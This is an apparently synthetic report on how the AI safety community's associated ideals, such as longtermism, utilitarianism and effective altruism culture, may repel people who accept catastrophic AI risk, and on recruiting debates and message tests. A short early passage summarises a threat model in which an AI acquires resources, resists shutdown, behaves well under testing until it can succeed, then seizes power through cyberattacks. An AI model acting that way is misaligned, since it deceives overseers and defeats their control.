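# Why some people who accept the case for catastrophic AI risk are put off by the AI safety community

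## What a newcomer to AI safety joins

People disagree about what counts as AI safety. The simplest definition includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition fits poorly with how people in the field think and talk. Many of these people worry more narrowly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisers, funders and volunteers who work to prevent such a catastrophe, and the social networks that connect them.

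A newcomer who shares the worry about AI soon finds that many members of the community also share views on ethics, the far future, diet, relationships and how to reason. A "bundled ideal" here means a value, belief or way of living that is common in the community but not required by the argument about AI risk. A person could accept the argument but stay away because they dislike the bundled ideals.

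A similar but distinct complaint is easier to find in print. Some people joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to fight poverty or disease, and now dislike its association with AI. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, protests that a movement that paid for bed nets has become famous for the view that AI will kill everyone, which many members do not share. Her complaint is evidence of altruists' discomfort with AI, but only weak evidence about whether people who fear AI are uncomfortable with altruists.

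### The core claim

The argument at the centre of the field has four parts, which together make up the core claim:

1. People may build AI systems that reason and plan much better than humans do.
2. Such systems may be hard to control.
3. A loss of control could be catastrophic, up to and including human extinction.
4. Work now can make that catastrophe less likely.

Sam Bowman (2022), a language model researcher, filled in the steps in *AI Safety and Neighboring Communities*, a guide for newcomers. He argued that most simple goals become dangerous when a very capable system pursues them without limit, because almost any goal gives the system a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. In his example, a machine that computes ever more digits of pi eventually needs all the energy the sun puts out. A system could understand human values well and still have no reason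 to act on them. Testing might not expose the problem, because a system that understood it could not yet succeed could behave well until it was able to. After that, an internet connection might be enough for it to gain power, for example through cyberattacks on banks.

He reported a consensus in the field that these risks could become concrete within about 4 to 25 years (from 2026 onwards) and had a more than 10% chance of leading to a global catastrophe. He thought a worldwide halt might be undesirable or impossible, and he saw one alternative. Researchers would have to find robust ways to align AI with its operators' goals, every group able to build such AI would have to use those methods, and someone would have to govern the operators.

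Critics dispute several of these steps, especially the assumption that real systems pursue goals as single-mindedly as the pi machine does. Someone who stays away for that reason has rejected the core claim, and the ideals bundled with it may play no part in their decision.

Parts 1 and 2 are predictions about technology, with no ethics in them. Part 3 needs only the judgement that mass death is terrible, which nearly every moral outlook includes. Part 4 is a practical bet. So the core claim does not require the following:

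- a special concern for people who will live thousands of years from now
- the theory that morality consists in maximising total well-being
- a pledge to give away part of one's income
- a vegan diet or an unconventional love life
- a habit of putting numbers on one's beliefs and betting on them
- any hope that AI will bring about a utopia, or should one day take over from humans in shaping the future

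The core claim leaves open what any particular person should do about it. A medical student who accepts all four parts still has to decide whether to leave medicine, and for that she needs some way to compare one good cause with another. The bundled ideals most naturally come in here, because effective altruism has a ready method for comparing causes. She could also decide based on her talents, her interests or her family, as people usually do.

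The history of the idea also suggests that it doesn't depend on the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that in 1960, long before the community existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. More recently, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, based a case for caution on engineering practice. Ordinary AI research tries to show what a system can do and rewards good average performance, whereas safety research has to show what a system cannot be made to do, so the rare failures are what matter. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 0.1% could contain the disaster. Navaie compares this with commercial aviation, which aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, though he offers the figure as an analogy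 and not as a target for AI. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a central figure in the community, with first framing the problem as one of prevention, but an engineer could follow the reasoning from there without sharing any of Bostrom's other views.

### Where the forums, money and recruits came from

Even if the core claim can stand alone, newcomers often encounter it alongside other beliefs because two movements took it up early and built most of the places where people would come across it.

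The rationalist community is the social circle around the forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason better in daily life and in major decisions. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, writes as a critical neighbour who has known the group for nearly twenty years. He traces it to Overcoming Bias, a personal blog from about 2006, and describes how it grew into a set of institutions powerful enough to shape the future of AI. The community was concerned about AI early on because Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its originators, was also one of the first writers on AI safety. According to Bowman, the Center for Applied Rationality, an early organisation that taught reasoning skills, ran workshops that pushed participants hard to work on AI risks. A fair number of long-serving safety researchers entered the field through rationalism.

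Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and society who has studied AI safety from outside, described the movement's origins in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She said its founders were philosophy graduate students at Oxford and Cambridge who wanted to apply utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. One early idea was "earning to give", which meant taking the best-paid job available and donating 10% of the income, then gradually more. The movement became interested in AI because its members looked for large problems that few others were working on. Global catastrophes fitted that description, and members with strong computing skills drifted towards AI.

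Some members also adopted longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a central moral priority because so many people may live in it. Longtermism makes preventing extinction look even more important. Many people encountered AI risk and longtermism in the same books.

From these two movements the field got its forums (LessWrong, the EA Forum and the more technical Alignment Forum), its conferences, its career advice and its donors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn among the most influential donors. Moskovitz's philanthropy, Coefficient Giving, was formerly called Open Philanthropy. Insiders do not dispute the field's origin in these movements. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?* (2025) is a LessWrong post about field-building, the insiders' term for the courses, groups,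 fellowships and grants that bring more people in. It starts from the premise that AI safety emerged from the rationalist and EA communities and, though it looks for errors, concludes that they did a pretty good job overall.

Much of that recruiting happens face to face. One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, who runs such programmes, was struck by how often its case studies depended on a personal connection or direct encouragement, usually at a workshop or other in-person event. A newcomer who arrives this way gets to know particular people before learning about the research field, and encounters their other opinions too.

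### A map from 2022

Bowman's guide is useful because he wrote it for this kind of newcomer, someone from mainstream AI research who was about to encounter unfamiliar subcultures and ideologies. He explained what each had to do with AI safety. He warned that the guide reflected his own familiarity with these groups and would soon be out of date.

He said effective altruism and the rationalists were connected to AI safety for historical reasons, having supplied it with people, attention and money. He wrote that longtermism was "not related in any deep way", since AI risk would matter enormously to people already alive. He included it because many people in AI safety believed it and the press kept writing about it. He added that it had some of the "weirdest optics" of any group on the map.

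Bowman described three more groups. AGI optimists hold that building aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can do, would lead to a galaxy-spanning utopia. Bowman found this view fairly common within AI safety, and influential in the creation of OpenAI and DeepMind, even though it is in tension with the fear of catastrophe. The AI ethics community works on the harms of present technology, such as bias. Some of its technical questions overlap with those of AI safety, but Bowman described a cultural gap between the two. AI ethics was openly on the political left and hostile to large technology companies, while AI safety people avoided contentious politics and tried to build coalitions. The last group, long-term AI governance, was arguably a branch of AI safety. He called it "much less culturally weird" because its members worked closely with government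 officials.

That remark about governance means that the amount of bundled culture a newcomer met in 2022 depended on how they entered the field. His lists of influential people and institutions also overlap. Open Philanthropy appears under AI safety, effective altruism and longtermism, and Yudkowsky under both AI safety and the rationalists. A newcomer could understand that longtermism and AI safety were separate ideas and still find the same funder behind both.

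The map soon became outdated. It names the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried as the source of much explicitly longtermist funding, and his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. By June 2024 even the field's name had become contested, and Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) observed that everyone claimed to support AI safety but meant different things by it.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes the six groups that shape AI politics after the American midterm elections of November 2026: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. It does not list effective altruism, longtermism or the rationalists separately, though they made up half of Bowman's list of neighbours. Gage summarises the AI Safety faction's belief in political terms, saying that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so the leading laboratories need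 binding rules now and both parties must treat the issue as their own. In 2022 many people in AI governance thought nobody understood the problem well enough for sweeping regulation to be productive. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit on the safety side, and political committees aligned with AI Safety or the AI Populists spent $44.4 million on the elections, compared with $27.9 million from the Tech Right.

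Part of the contrast arises because Bowman mapped subcultures and Gage maps political blocs. Gage's guide shows that a person can now come across the core claim in an election campaign, without going through a forum or reading group, but it does not show that the old social ties have gone.

### How the community reproduces itself

In 2022, Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying how a small group's ideas had spread so fast. To identify who did AI safety work, they started with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, and the projects it supported. They then analysed the field's "epistemic culture", the shared habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They examined the community's organisations and practices, but did not survey newcomers or count how many left.

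*Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025), the Science & Justice Research Center's notice for a later talk, lists the four sites the researchers concentrated on: online community-building through career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. The researchers argue that community-building and knowledge production at these sites reinforce each other.

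On Overthink, Ahmed describes how people join the AI safety community. Recruits tend to come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some from philosophy. They start with blogs and a common set of books: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Some begin to write research and post it on the forums without peer review, and others build on it at once because they feel a strong sense of urgency. Donors fund nonprofits, think tanks and polling organisations, which take the ideas to journalists and officials. Students then ask their universities for courses on alignment and form campus groups, and new recruits start with the same books.

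If this is right, newcomers encounter the bundled ideals through the reading list, without anyone having to impose them. A student who wants to understand AI risk picks up a book that also argues for longtermism. Such books will attract some students and irritate others, but the study follows people who joined the field, so it can't be used to estimate the proportions.

There are reasons to discount this picture somewhat. The Future Fund supported effective altruist and longtermist causes by design, so a search that begins with its grants will find those ideas nearly everywhere and is likely to miss a researcher who works on the same problems with an ordinary university grant. Ahmed is also a critic who regards much of the alarm about AI as hype. The study appeared in a special issue whose editors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, think a small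 group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can say. In a later talk, she replaced the term "epistemic culture" with the stronger "epistemic monoculture". However, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, found more dissent from the standard view of the risk than its author had expected. The sample is small, but it suggests that reading the same material does not lead people to the same opinions, at least among those senior enough to be interviewed.

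The central observation survives these doubts, since Bowman, a sympathetic insider who started from his own acquaintances, drew much the same overlapping circles.

### Five ways a bundled ideal could repel someone

The overlap alone does not show that anyone is driven off. But there are five plausible ways the ideal could lead someone to stay away, and they call for different remedies.

1. People mistake the ideal for a premise of the argument. They hear that AI risk matters because of the trillions who may live in the future, they do not accept that such people have a claim on them, and they conclude that AI risk does not matter. Honest history can encourage the mistake. Ahmed explained to her podcast audience that fears about AI came out of a group that was thinking about human flourishing centuries ahead. That describes how some people arrived at the belief, and a listener can easily take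 it for what the belief rests on. Scholars who study "tacit assumptions" behind the risk, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, do, face the same problem of separating what the argument needs from what its best-known advocates happen to think. This is the only one of the five routes that can cost the community a person's agreement as well as their company, and a better statement of the argument might be enough to fix it.

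2. The group enforces the ideal socially. Here the newcomer has no quarrel with the argument and simply does not enjoy the room. There need be no rule. Jokes, invitations and raised eyebrows will do, and so will the assumption that everyone present is comfortable with very blunt speech, with bets on personal matters, or with polyamory. The effect should be strongest where work and social life overlap most, and weak in a government office.

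3. The ideal makes the risk claim look like a badge of group identity. The hearer never gets as far as weighing the claim, because it sounds like the sort of thing that sort of person says. Vocabulary is often enough. An earlier edition of Gage's *The AI Factions* has a "terminology decoder" that treats wording as a tell: "safety" means extinction risk to one faction and bias and discrimination to another. People who do accept the core claim may then avoid saying so, in case others take them for members.

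4. Association with the ideal costs people their reputation. Someone may accept the argument and like the company, and still reckon that a link to effective altruism would hurt them with an employer, a department or an electorate. The price depends on outsiders and can change quickly. Political committees backed by Meta and OpenAI call the community "doomers", and in September 2026 an account linked to the US Department of War attacked effective altruism by name, as Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, describes. The cost also runs the other way, as it does for Olvera's bed-net donors, so a report that someone has dropped the EA label is not yet evidence that they were worried about AI.

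5. People who hold the ideal control access to jobs and money. Where a few donors pay for most of the positions, an applicant who does not share their outlook may lose out, or may expect to and never apply. Nobody has to discriminate on purpose. Funders back people they have met, and they meet them at the events their own grants pay for. The reach of a single donor can be surprising: Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer on the camps for new AI journalists, discloses that Coefficient Giving, one of the major players he describes, funds the journalism centre where he works. Company payrolls have since given safety researchers another way to earn a living, though at Anthropic, the best known of the safety-minded employers, Moskovitz and Tallinn were among the early investors.

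## Longtermism as the recruiting argument

Effective altruists recruited many of the people who work on AI risk, and for years most of them did it in stages. They began with the idea of comparing ways to do good, then introduced longtermism. From there they argued that the best thing anyone could do might be to reduce existential risk (x-risk), meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They introduced AI last, as one of the largest such risks.

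Starting with longtermism meant that recruiters did not have to persuade anyone that AI would probably kill them, because if the future could hold trillions of people, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction outweighs almost every other problem. But newcomers had to accept a disputed claim in ethics before the subject of AI came up. In 2022 and 2023, several insiders argued that this approach was losing people who disliked the philosophy but would have accepted the danger of AI on its own. Such people are the reverse of Olvera's bed-net donors, and none of the insiders had counted them.

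### The case for a shorter route

Neel Nanda (2022) used himself as an example in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He had recently joined Anthropic and worked full-time on AI safety, but he was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, cared significantly more about people alive now than about people in the distant future, and did not really identify as a longtermist. As far as he could tell, these disagreements had no important effect on what he should do.

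He thought the pitch needed only two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that pandemics, including engineered ones, have at least a 0.1% chance. On nearly any moral view, someone who believes either claim has a strong reason to act. People already expect bridges and planes to fail far less often than one time in a thousand.

His minimum case for the AI claim was roughly this. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and evolution produced it under severe constraints, such as scarce energy and the width of the birth canal, so engineers may well go further. A less intelligent species lives at the mercy of a more intelligent one, as gorillas live at ours. Like Bowman, he thought a capable system with the wrong goal might have a reason to compete with people for power. AI research was also less than 70 years old, which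 left plenty of time for this to happen in his lifetime. He estimated the risk at 10–20%, but argued that 1% was enough.

He left out the philosophy because each extra claim is another one the listener might reject. In the discussion under his essay, he said he had a limited ability to convince people of weird ideas and wanted to use it on the probabilities. He thought someone who accepts those would agree with most of the practical advice, while someone who accepts only the moral claim about future people would disagree with most of it.

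Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander made much the same case in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), and afterwards apologised to Nanda for "accidentally plagiarizing him". Alexander noticed that the word "long-termism" was spreading through the movement's branding just as the forecast dates for powerful AI were getting close. He cited a report by Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those numbers, AI might kill a reader under about 50, along with everyone they know. Recruiters could have opened with that risk, but they were asking people about their descendants in the year 30,000 instead.

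Alexander then checked whether longtermism leads to different actions from a thoughtful concern for the next hundred years, and found that it sometimes does. Suppose a donor can either lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain, or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist would much prefer to prevent the war, because it would also stop all future generations from being born. But Alexander admitted that he had to invent the certainty to make the two options equal, and he doubted that real choices often look like this. So he advised philosophers to be open about their longtermism if it was what moved them, and everyone else to talk about x-risk. Arguments with newcomers would then at least be about what mattered,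 which was whether there was a high chance of everyone dying soon.

Claire Zabel, who led the team that funded longtermist recruiting at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was in a position to act on the idea. She wrote the memo *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel, 2023) for a retreat in July 2022 and published it, lightly edited, the following June. It described most of her colleagues as "EA-first", meaning that they had come to x-risk through altruism, and some of them through longtermism after that. By 2022 many had been worrying mainly about AI and pandemics for some time and expected to continue, but they still recruited people by the route they had happened to take themselves.

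She imagined everyone working on existential risk waking up with no memory of how they got there, and then hearing the arguments that catastrophe might be close. She doubted they would decide that the best way to get help was to teach people effective altruism, then the philosophy of the far future, and only then the danger. That plan would sound too complicated, and it would demand things of recruits that the work does not. It would seem more natural to tell people that "you and your loved ones might literally die" because a small group was being reckless with technology.

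Zabel was the most specific of the three about who might be missing. She suggested that some people find effective altruism too utilitarian or too philosophical, perhaps without realising it, and that for others it clashes with their tastes, interests or way of life. She had in mind people who seem to agree with the ideas but then go and do something they find more exciting, rather than people who reject the ideas outright. Her only evidence was that she sometimes saw "hints" of this.

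She also thought the case had been weaker ten years earlier, when x-risk seemed remote and people might have needed longtermism to care about it. Since then, AI had visibly improved, more credible people had voiced concern, and COVID-19 had shown how badly respected institutions could handle a disaster. She suggested that insiders were slow to adjust partly because they assumed that what had convinced them would convince others, and partly because people who had thrived in a philosophical movement might be reluctant to give up the philosophy. She recommended a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years and many experiments, while keeping the old route strong.

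### Counting only people alive now

Even without counting future people, a small reduction in extinction risk can save many lives in expectation. Suppose a programme cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.99%. With about 8.2 billion people alive today, that would save 820,000 lives in expectation (8.2 billion × 0.0001).

Whether this is a good use of money depends on the price. One critic in the discussion of Nanda's essay put the cost of saving a life with malaria medicine at about $4,500. At that rate 820,000 lives cost $3.7 billion, so a donor who cares only about the living should prefer the x-risk programme if it costs less than that. Commenters there and under a later post, *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, made guesses that imply these prices for the same 0.01-point cut:

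- $260 million, if a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project ($26 billion) would reduce the risk by a full percentage point
- under $1 billion, if a cut of 0.1 points costs under $10 billion
- $7.4 billion, if saving a living person this way costs $9,000
- $10 billion, if a cut of 0.1 points costs $100 billion

Two of the estimates make reducing extinction risk more cost-effective than malaria medicine, and two make it less. All of them are partly guesswork, because nobody knows how much a given project reduces the risk. Longtermism may well decide which cause an altruist chooses if she compares causes by cost per life, and Nanda was too quick to call it a distraction for that audience. But few people choose a career that way. Zabel hoped to reach people like an engineer who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing her children, and who has reason to work on the problem even if the money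 would save more lives if spent on malaria.

### How each further ideal narrows the field

Nanda suggested thinking of people as having two separate traits: how easily they accept the case for x-risk and how easily they accept longtermism. The two overlap only partly, so a recruiter who selects for both loses people who would have been useful.

Suppose 1,000 people accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that half of them would also accept longtermism and 60% would accept utilitarianism, to take two ideals as examples. If the two are independent, a group that expects its members to accept both keeps 0.5 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 300 people. If people who accept one tend to accept the other, the group keeps more, up to 500 if everyone who accepts longtermism also accepts utilitarianism. If people who accept one tend to reject the other, it could keep as few as 100. Ideals learned from the same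 books and teachers probably do go together, so the group would probably lose fewer than the 700 people it would lose if they were independent. It loses people this way only if it expects agreement or newcomers believe that it does.

The filter accounts for only the number of people, not how much work each does. If the 300 are much more dedicated than the others, the group may not have lost much. Dropping both requirements still produces more work overall unless the average contribution falls below 30% of the 300's average.

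The percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* guesses that there is a 10–40% chance that talk of longtermism alienated a number of less philosophical but very able people who would otherwise have done useful work on AI safety. Even its author, a critic of longtermist outreach, therefore thinks this probably didn't happen.

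### Doubts about the recruits it would bring

Zabel herself gave the strongest evidence against her proposal. She knew of relatively few people working full-time on risks from AI or biotechnology who had been brought in by the x-risk argument alone. A surprisingly large share had come through effective altruism, even allowing for how much of the recruiting effort had gone into it. That allowance is hard to make, because funders had paid for recruitment through effective altruism for a decade and had hardly tried using the x-risk argument alone. People in these jobs would mostly have come through effective altruism even if the other approach worked just as well. In 2023, Zabel added a note saying that the shortage of people recruited by the x-risk argument alone had seemed more real in 2022.

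Some people who replied to her saw a deeper reason for the shortage. Nick Laing argued that lasting movements, from religions to civil rights, rest on a developed philosophy. He expected that many people would hear about x-risk and agree, but that very few would devote their lives to it. He called this a moderately thought-through hot take and invited someone to prove him wrong by starting an x-risk group from outside effective altruism.

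Jelle Donders worried more about how such recruits would think. An effective altruist takes x-risk seriously as long as it looks like the top priority, and can switch if another cause overtakes it. Someone who joined only because of x-risk has no habit of comparing causes, and a movement of such people could become dogmatic. Ollie Base, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, similarly argued that if the movement had settled in the early 2010s on the simple message that good charities are very effective, it might have taken much longer to notice AI at all. Nanda had anticipated this objection and called it valid, but he accepted the trade-off for introductory material and wanted people to learn to compare causes later.

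The worry about quality has some support. Justen, Base and Li surveyed 19 AI safety experts in 2023 for a meeting of effective altruism's organisers. Most thought that engaging with the movement improves people's safety work, such as by improving their reasoning and priorities, though some said it also steers promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive questions. The three organisers warned that their contacts were less likely to include experts who think it makes the work worse. One of the most strongly held opinions among respondents working on governance was that the field should include many more people who are not into effective altruism.

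William MacAskill, whose book on longtermism was about to come out, replied to Alexander. He wanted to promote both ideas and see which caught on, but he preferred to recruit people to a goal rather than a means. If campaigners tell people to eat less meat for their health, some will replace beef with chicken, which doesn't help chickens. Similarly, people who learn how important AI is but care only about the present generation might decide that a chance at digital immortality is worth a small risk, and try to speed up AI. Others might drift away if progress slowed. Longtermists also care about outcomes that kill nobody, such as an AI permanently locking in bad values.

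Others in that discussion pointed out that an argument without longtermism has to show instead that catastrophe is likely enough to worry about. "You and everyone you know might die" is a strong opening if the chance is 10%, but a weak one if it is 0.1%. One commenter thought the arguments for high probabilities were brittle. The argument without longtermism therefore depends on a disputed forecast, while the longtermist one depends on a disputed moral claim. People who ran introductory courses disagreed about which is harder to accept. Nanda found that many participants thought longtermism weird, while another organiser found that participants accepted it easily and had more trouble with the probabilities. Both were describing people who had signed up for a course on effective altruism, so neither could say much about those who had stayed away.

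Both sides raised concerns about honesty. Zabel felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on one particular problem. A commenter, JBentham, replied that it is also dicey to win people over with reasons other than the ones you find most compelling. Arepo objected to the word "existential", arguing that a recruiter who says "we want to stop you dying" and then ignores disasters that kill 90% of people has misled someone.

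### The move to "global catastrophic risks"

The vocabulary did change, and Barnes (2023) listed signs of the shift that November in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*. Open Philanthropy's "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team, the one Zabel had written from, had become "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The Longtermism Fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. The donor organisation Giving What We Can had a new cause area with the stated aim of reducing global catastrophic risks, meaning the risks of disasters that do enormous harm worldwide, whether or not humanity eventually recovers. Open Philanthropy also renamed its Longtermism team, the division that Zabel's team belonged to.

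Barnes was mildly against the change. To a longtermist who adds up well-being, a disaster that kills 99% of people is vastly better than one that kills everyone, provided the survivors recover. The new term mostly hides that difference, and it also leaves out work to make a surviving civilisation better. Barnes agreed that the change would probably bring in more money and people. But he guessed that the motive was almost entirely public relations, and he found it "somewhat deceptive" to change the sales pitch without changing the underlying views. He was also struck by how quickly the community had gone from celebrating longtermism to hardly using the word, with little explanation.

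The people who had made the changes disputed the motive. Zabel pointed out that she had drafted her memo in summer 2022, before the collapse of FTX and the bad publicity that followed. Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can was disappointed by the retreat from longtermism, but he said his organisation wanted a category that donors could support for different reasons and had found arguments like Zabel's convincing.

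A researcher called Vanessa gave the most direct answer. She had written under Zabel's memo that preventing an AI catastrophe was her life's mission, but she was not a longtermist and thought utilitarianism unsound as a moral philosophy. She cared far more about the people around her than about strangers, and she thought a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad as extinction. Barnes had written as if everyone doing the work were a longtermist and the new words were for outsiders, and Vanessa was a counterexample to both assumptions. Vanessa and Nanda show that people can accept the core claim, reject the moral theory and still do the work, but we can't tell from their cases how many others encountered the theory first and left.

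### Tests on the public

These were guesses about how people react, and hardly anyone had tested them. In 2022 MacAskill cited earlier message tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. By his account, longtermism and existential risk did about equally well with the educated public, and AI risk did poorly. A commenter replied that two of the three most successful messages were really about risk. In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies that compared the labels more directly.

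In one study of about 2,100 American adults, one group rated a set of terms, another rated descriptions of what the terms meant, and a third rated both together. The description of longtermism was mild, calling the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time". Longtermism did badly with all three groups, and it was the most common choice when people had to pick the item they liked least.

In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated terms, each presented with a description, on a seven-point scale. AI safety scored 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. In a random pairing, about 78% of people would be expected to rate AI safety above longtermism. Most users of the prediction site Manifold had wrongly expected both effective altruism and effective giving to score higher than the risk-related terms in Britain.

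In the remaining study, about 1,400 Americans saw either a moderate or a more controversial version of each cause. For AI, the moderate version described making it safe "through research and regulation", and the controversial one mentioned human extinction. Across the eight causes, people generally liked the controversial versions less. This is a problem for Nanda and Alexander, whose short route leads with extinction. "AI safety" may be popular partly because it sounds like ordinary product regulation.

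The results support the recruiters who wanted to stop leading with longtermism, but they are far from showing that it puts people off. A score of 4.75 is above the midpoint of the scale, so the British respondents mildly liked it on average. Younger people, the group student recruiters work with, liked it more than older people did. The studies also measured liking among the general public, most of whom will never consider a career in AI safety, and did not look separately at people who already accept the core claim. Rethink Priorities itself warned against drawing strong conclusions from pilots with so few wordings, and planned later tests of whether people would actually sign up for something.

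### How people have come in since

The best data on entry routes are from the same funder. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 25% named a university group, 20% named the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing came next with 11%, compared with 5% for MacAskill's. So in 2023 institutions with roots in effective altruism were still the main route into the field, although some of the university groups taught only AI safety. Because the survey reached only people who stayed (survivorship bias), it can't show whom those institutions put off.

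The post also includes eight career stories from people its author considered to be doing high-impact work. Four came to AI through effective altruism. Three began with AI itself: one decided in high school that human-level AI was coming, one had long thought superintelligence would be frightening, and one was given Bostrom's book on it in his first week at university. The last started with *The Precipice*, which makes the case about x-risk and the case about the future together. The three who began with AI later joined programmes the community ran, so they would have met its other ideas before long.

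The number of people working full-time on the risks of advanced AI has since grown from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Much of the growth came from deliberate recruiting and some from public interest. Some insiders still want recruits to learn the older ideas. One 80,000 Hours employee defends teaching them in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, and a commenter on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* was convinced that longtermist writing had significantly influenced most of the leading technical researchers. But newcomers can increasingly start with AI. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, trained 400 people in 2022 and 3,500 in 2024. Those totals don't show how many of them had heard of longtermism, or what they thought of it.

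## University groups and courses that teach AI risk without effective altruism

Before about 2022, the effective altruism club was often the only place on campus where students could discuss AI risk, and its syllabus included longtermism. Organisers have since set up clubs, courses and fellowships that teach AI safety alone. If effective altruism's ideals drive away people who accept the case for catastrophic AI risk, these newer groups should attract some of them.

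### Inside an effective altruism club

Dave Banerjee took the introductory course at Columbia University's effective altruism club and then spent a year as the club's president. After resigning, he described both experiences in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (Banerjee, 2023). He admitted that his summary of the eight-week course was exaggerated, but he thought it was close to what happened when the organiser was new and excited. In his summary, the first three weeks covered how much good a person can do, why some charities achieve far more than others, and empathy for animals. Week four was about the end of the world, week five about longtermism and week six about AI. Students gave their own opinions in week seven and heard about conferences, retreats and trips to the San Francisco Bay Area in week eight.

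Three months after he got involved, the movement flew him to San Francisco. He had about thirty one-to-one meetings at a conference and then went to a retreat, where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He didn't know enough to argue and had no time there to read opposing arguments. He went home calling himself a longtermist who prioritised AI safety. People in the movement approved of this without asking for his reasons, but they expected him to justify his later doubts.

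As president he did much the same to others. At the end of one course he asked five students which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three. *Bad omens in current community building*, an earlier critique that had influenced him, attributed this sort of pressure to the belief that the movement was short of talented people, which made producing "Highly Engaged EAs" the natural goal for a club.

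Banerjee thought the course worked as a filter. Students who liked the early weeks but rejected the later ones concluded that the club had no place for them, so those who stayed cared about extinction, longtermism and AI. The students who left were altruists put off by AI, as Banerjee partly was himself. Someone who came because of AI would instead have had to get through five weeks on other subjects first, ending with longtermism, though Banerjee doesn't describe anyone who gave up during those weeks. He also suspected that he was overestimating the organisers' influence, since the keenest members had probably held similar views before they arrived.

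A student at another university replied with an almost identical story, and felt certain that lying about prioritising AI safety would secure a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The head of the centre's university groups team shared some of Banerjee's worries. She said one of the most common reasons her team turned groups down was that the organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments for them. William MacAskill wrote that he had felt social pressure over his own beliefs, including to give high estimates of AI risk. He thought local groups made the problem worse because it is easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought carefully and reached their own conclusions.

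MacAskill's main suggestion was that AI safety should have its own movement. He feared that AI safety would end up "eating" effective altruism, and he was more concerned with preventing that than with making AI safety more welcoming.

Other people who replied blamed group culture. One organiser who knew groups of both kinds imagined two communities doing the same work. In one, everyone treats the importance of AI as self-evident and discourages questions. In the other, many members have tentatively reached the same conclusion, know how many assumptions it depends on, and can talk openly about the pressure to agree. A former worker at the Center for Applied Rationality made a similar distinction. Its workshops also used an intense atmosphere to open people's minds, but in that person's experience they taught ways of thinking and never discussed applying them to AI safety. That conflicts with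 Bowman's account of workshops that pushed people hard towards AI. If culture is the problem, a club that drops effective altruism but keeps the retreats could be just as stifling.

### An altruist who could not make up her mind about AI

A data scientist who helped run effective altruism's Finnish group liked the movement but could not decide whether AI was dangerous, even with a master's degree in machine learning. The people this report is mainly about have the opposite difficulty. In 2022 she published a long account of trying to find out.

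For several years she had avoided the question. At first she said she didn't know enough. Later she decided that she wasn't talented enough to work on AI risk, so her opinion didn't matter. When she finally read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2021, she took the risk less seriously because parts of the book were so strange, especially a proposal to borrow values from AIs built by aliens in other universes. She preferred *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, because it dealt with technology she recognised.

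She then took AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course run by effective altruists in Cambridge. The reading made her more fluent but didn't settle the matter. She noticed that she had started playing a character in discussions, someone who used the right slang, cited the right texts and talked about AI safety as something "we" should work on. She could update the character's opinions, but she couldn't tell whether she agreed with them.

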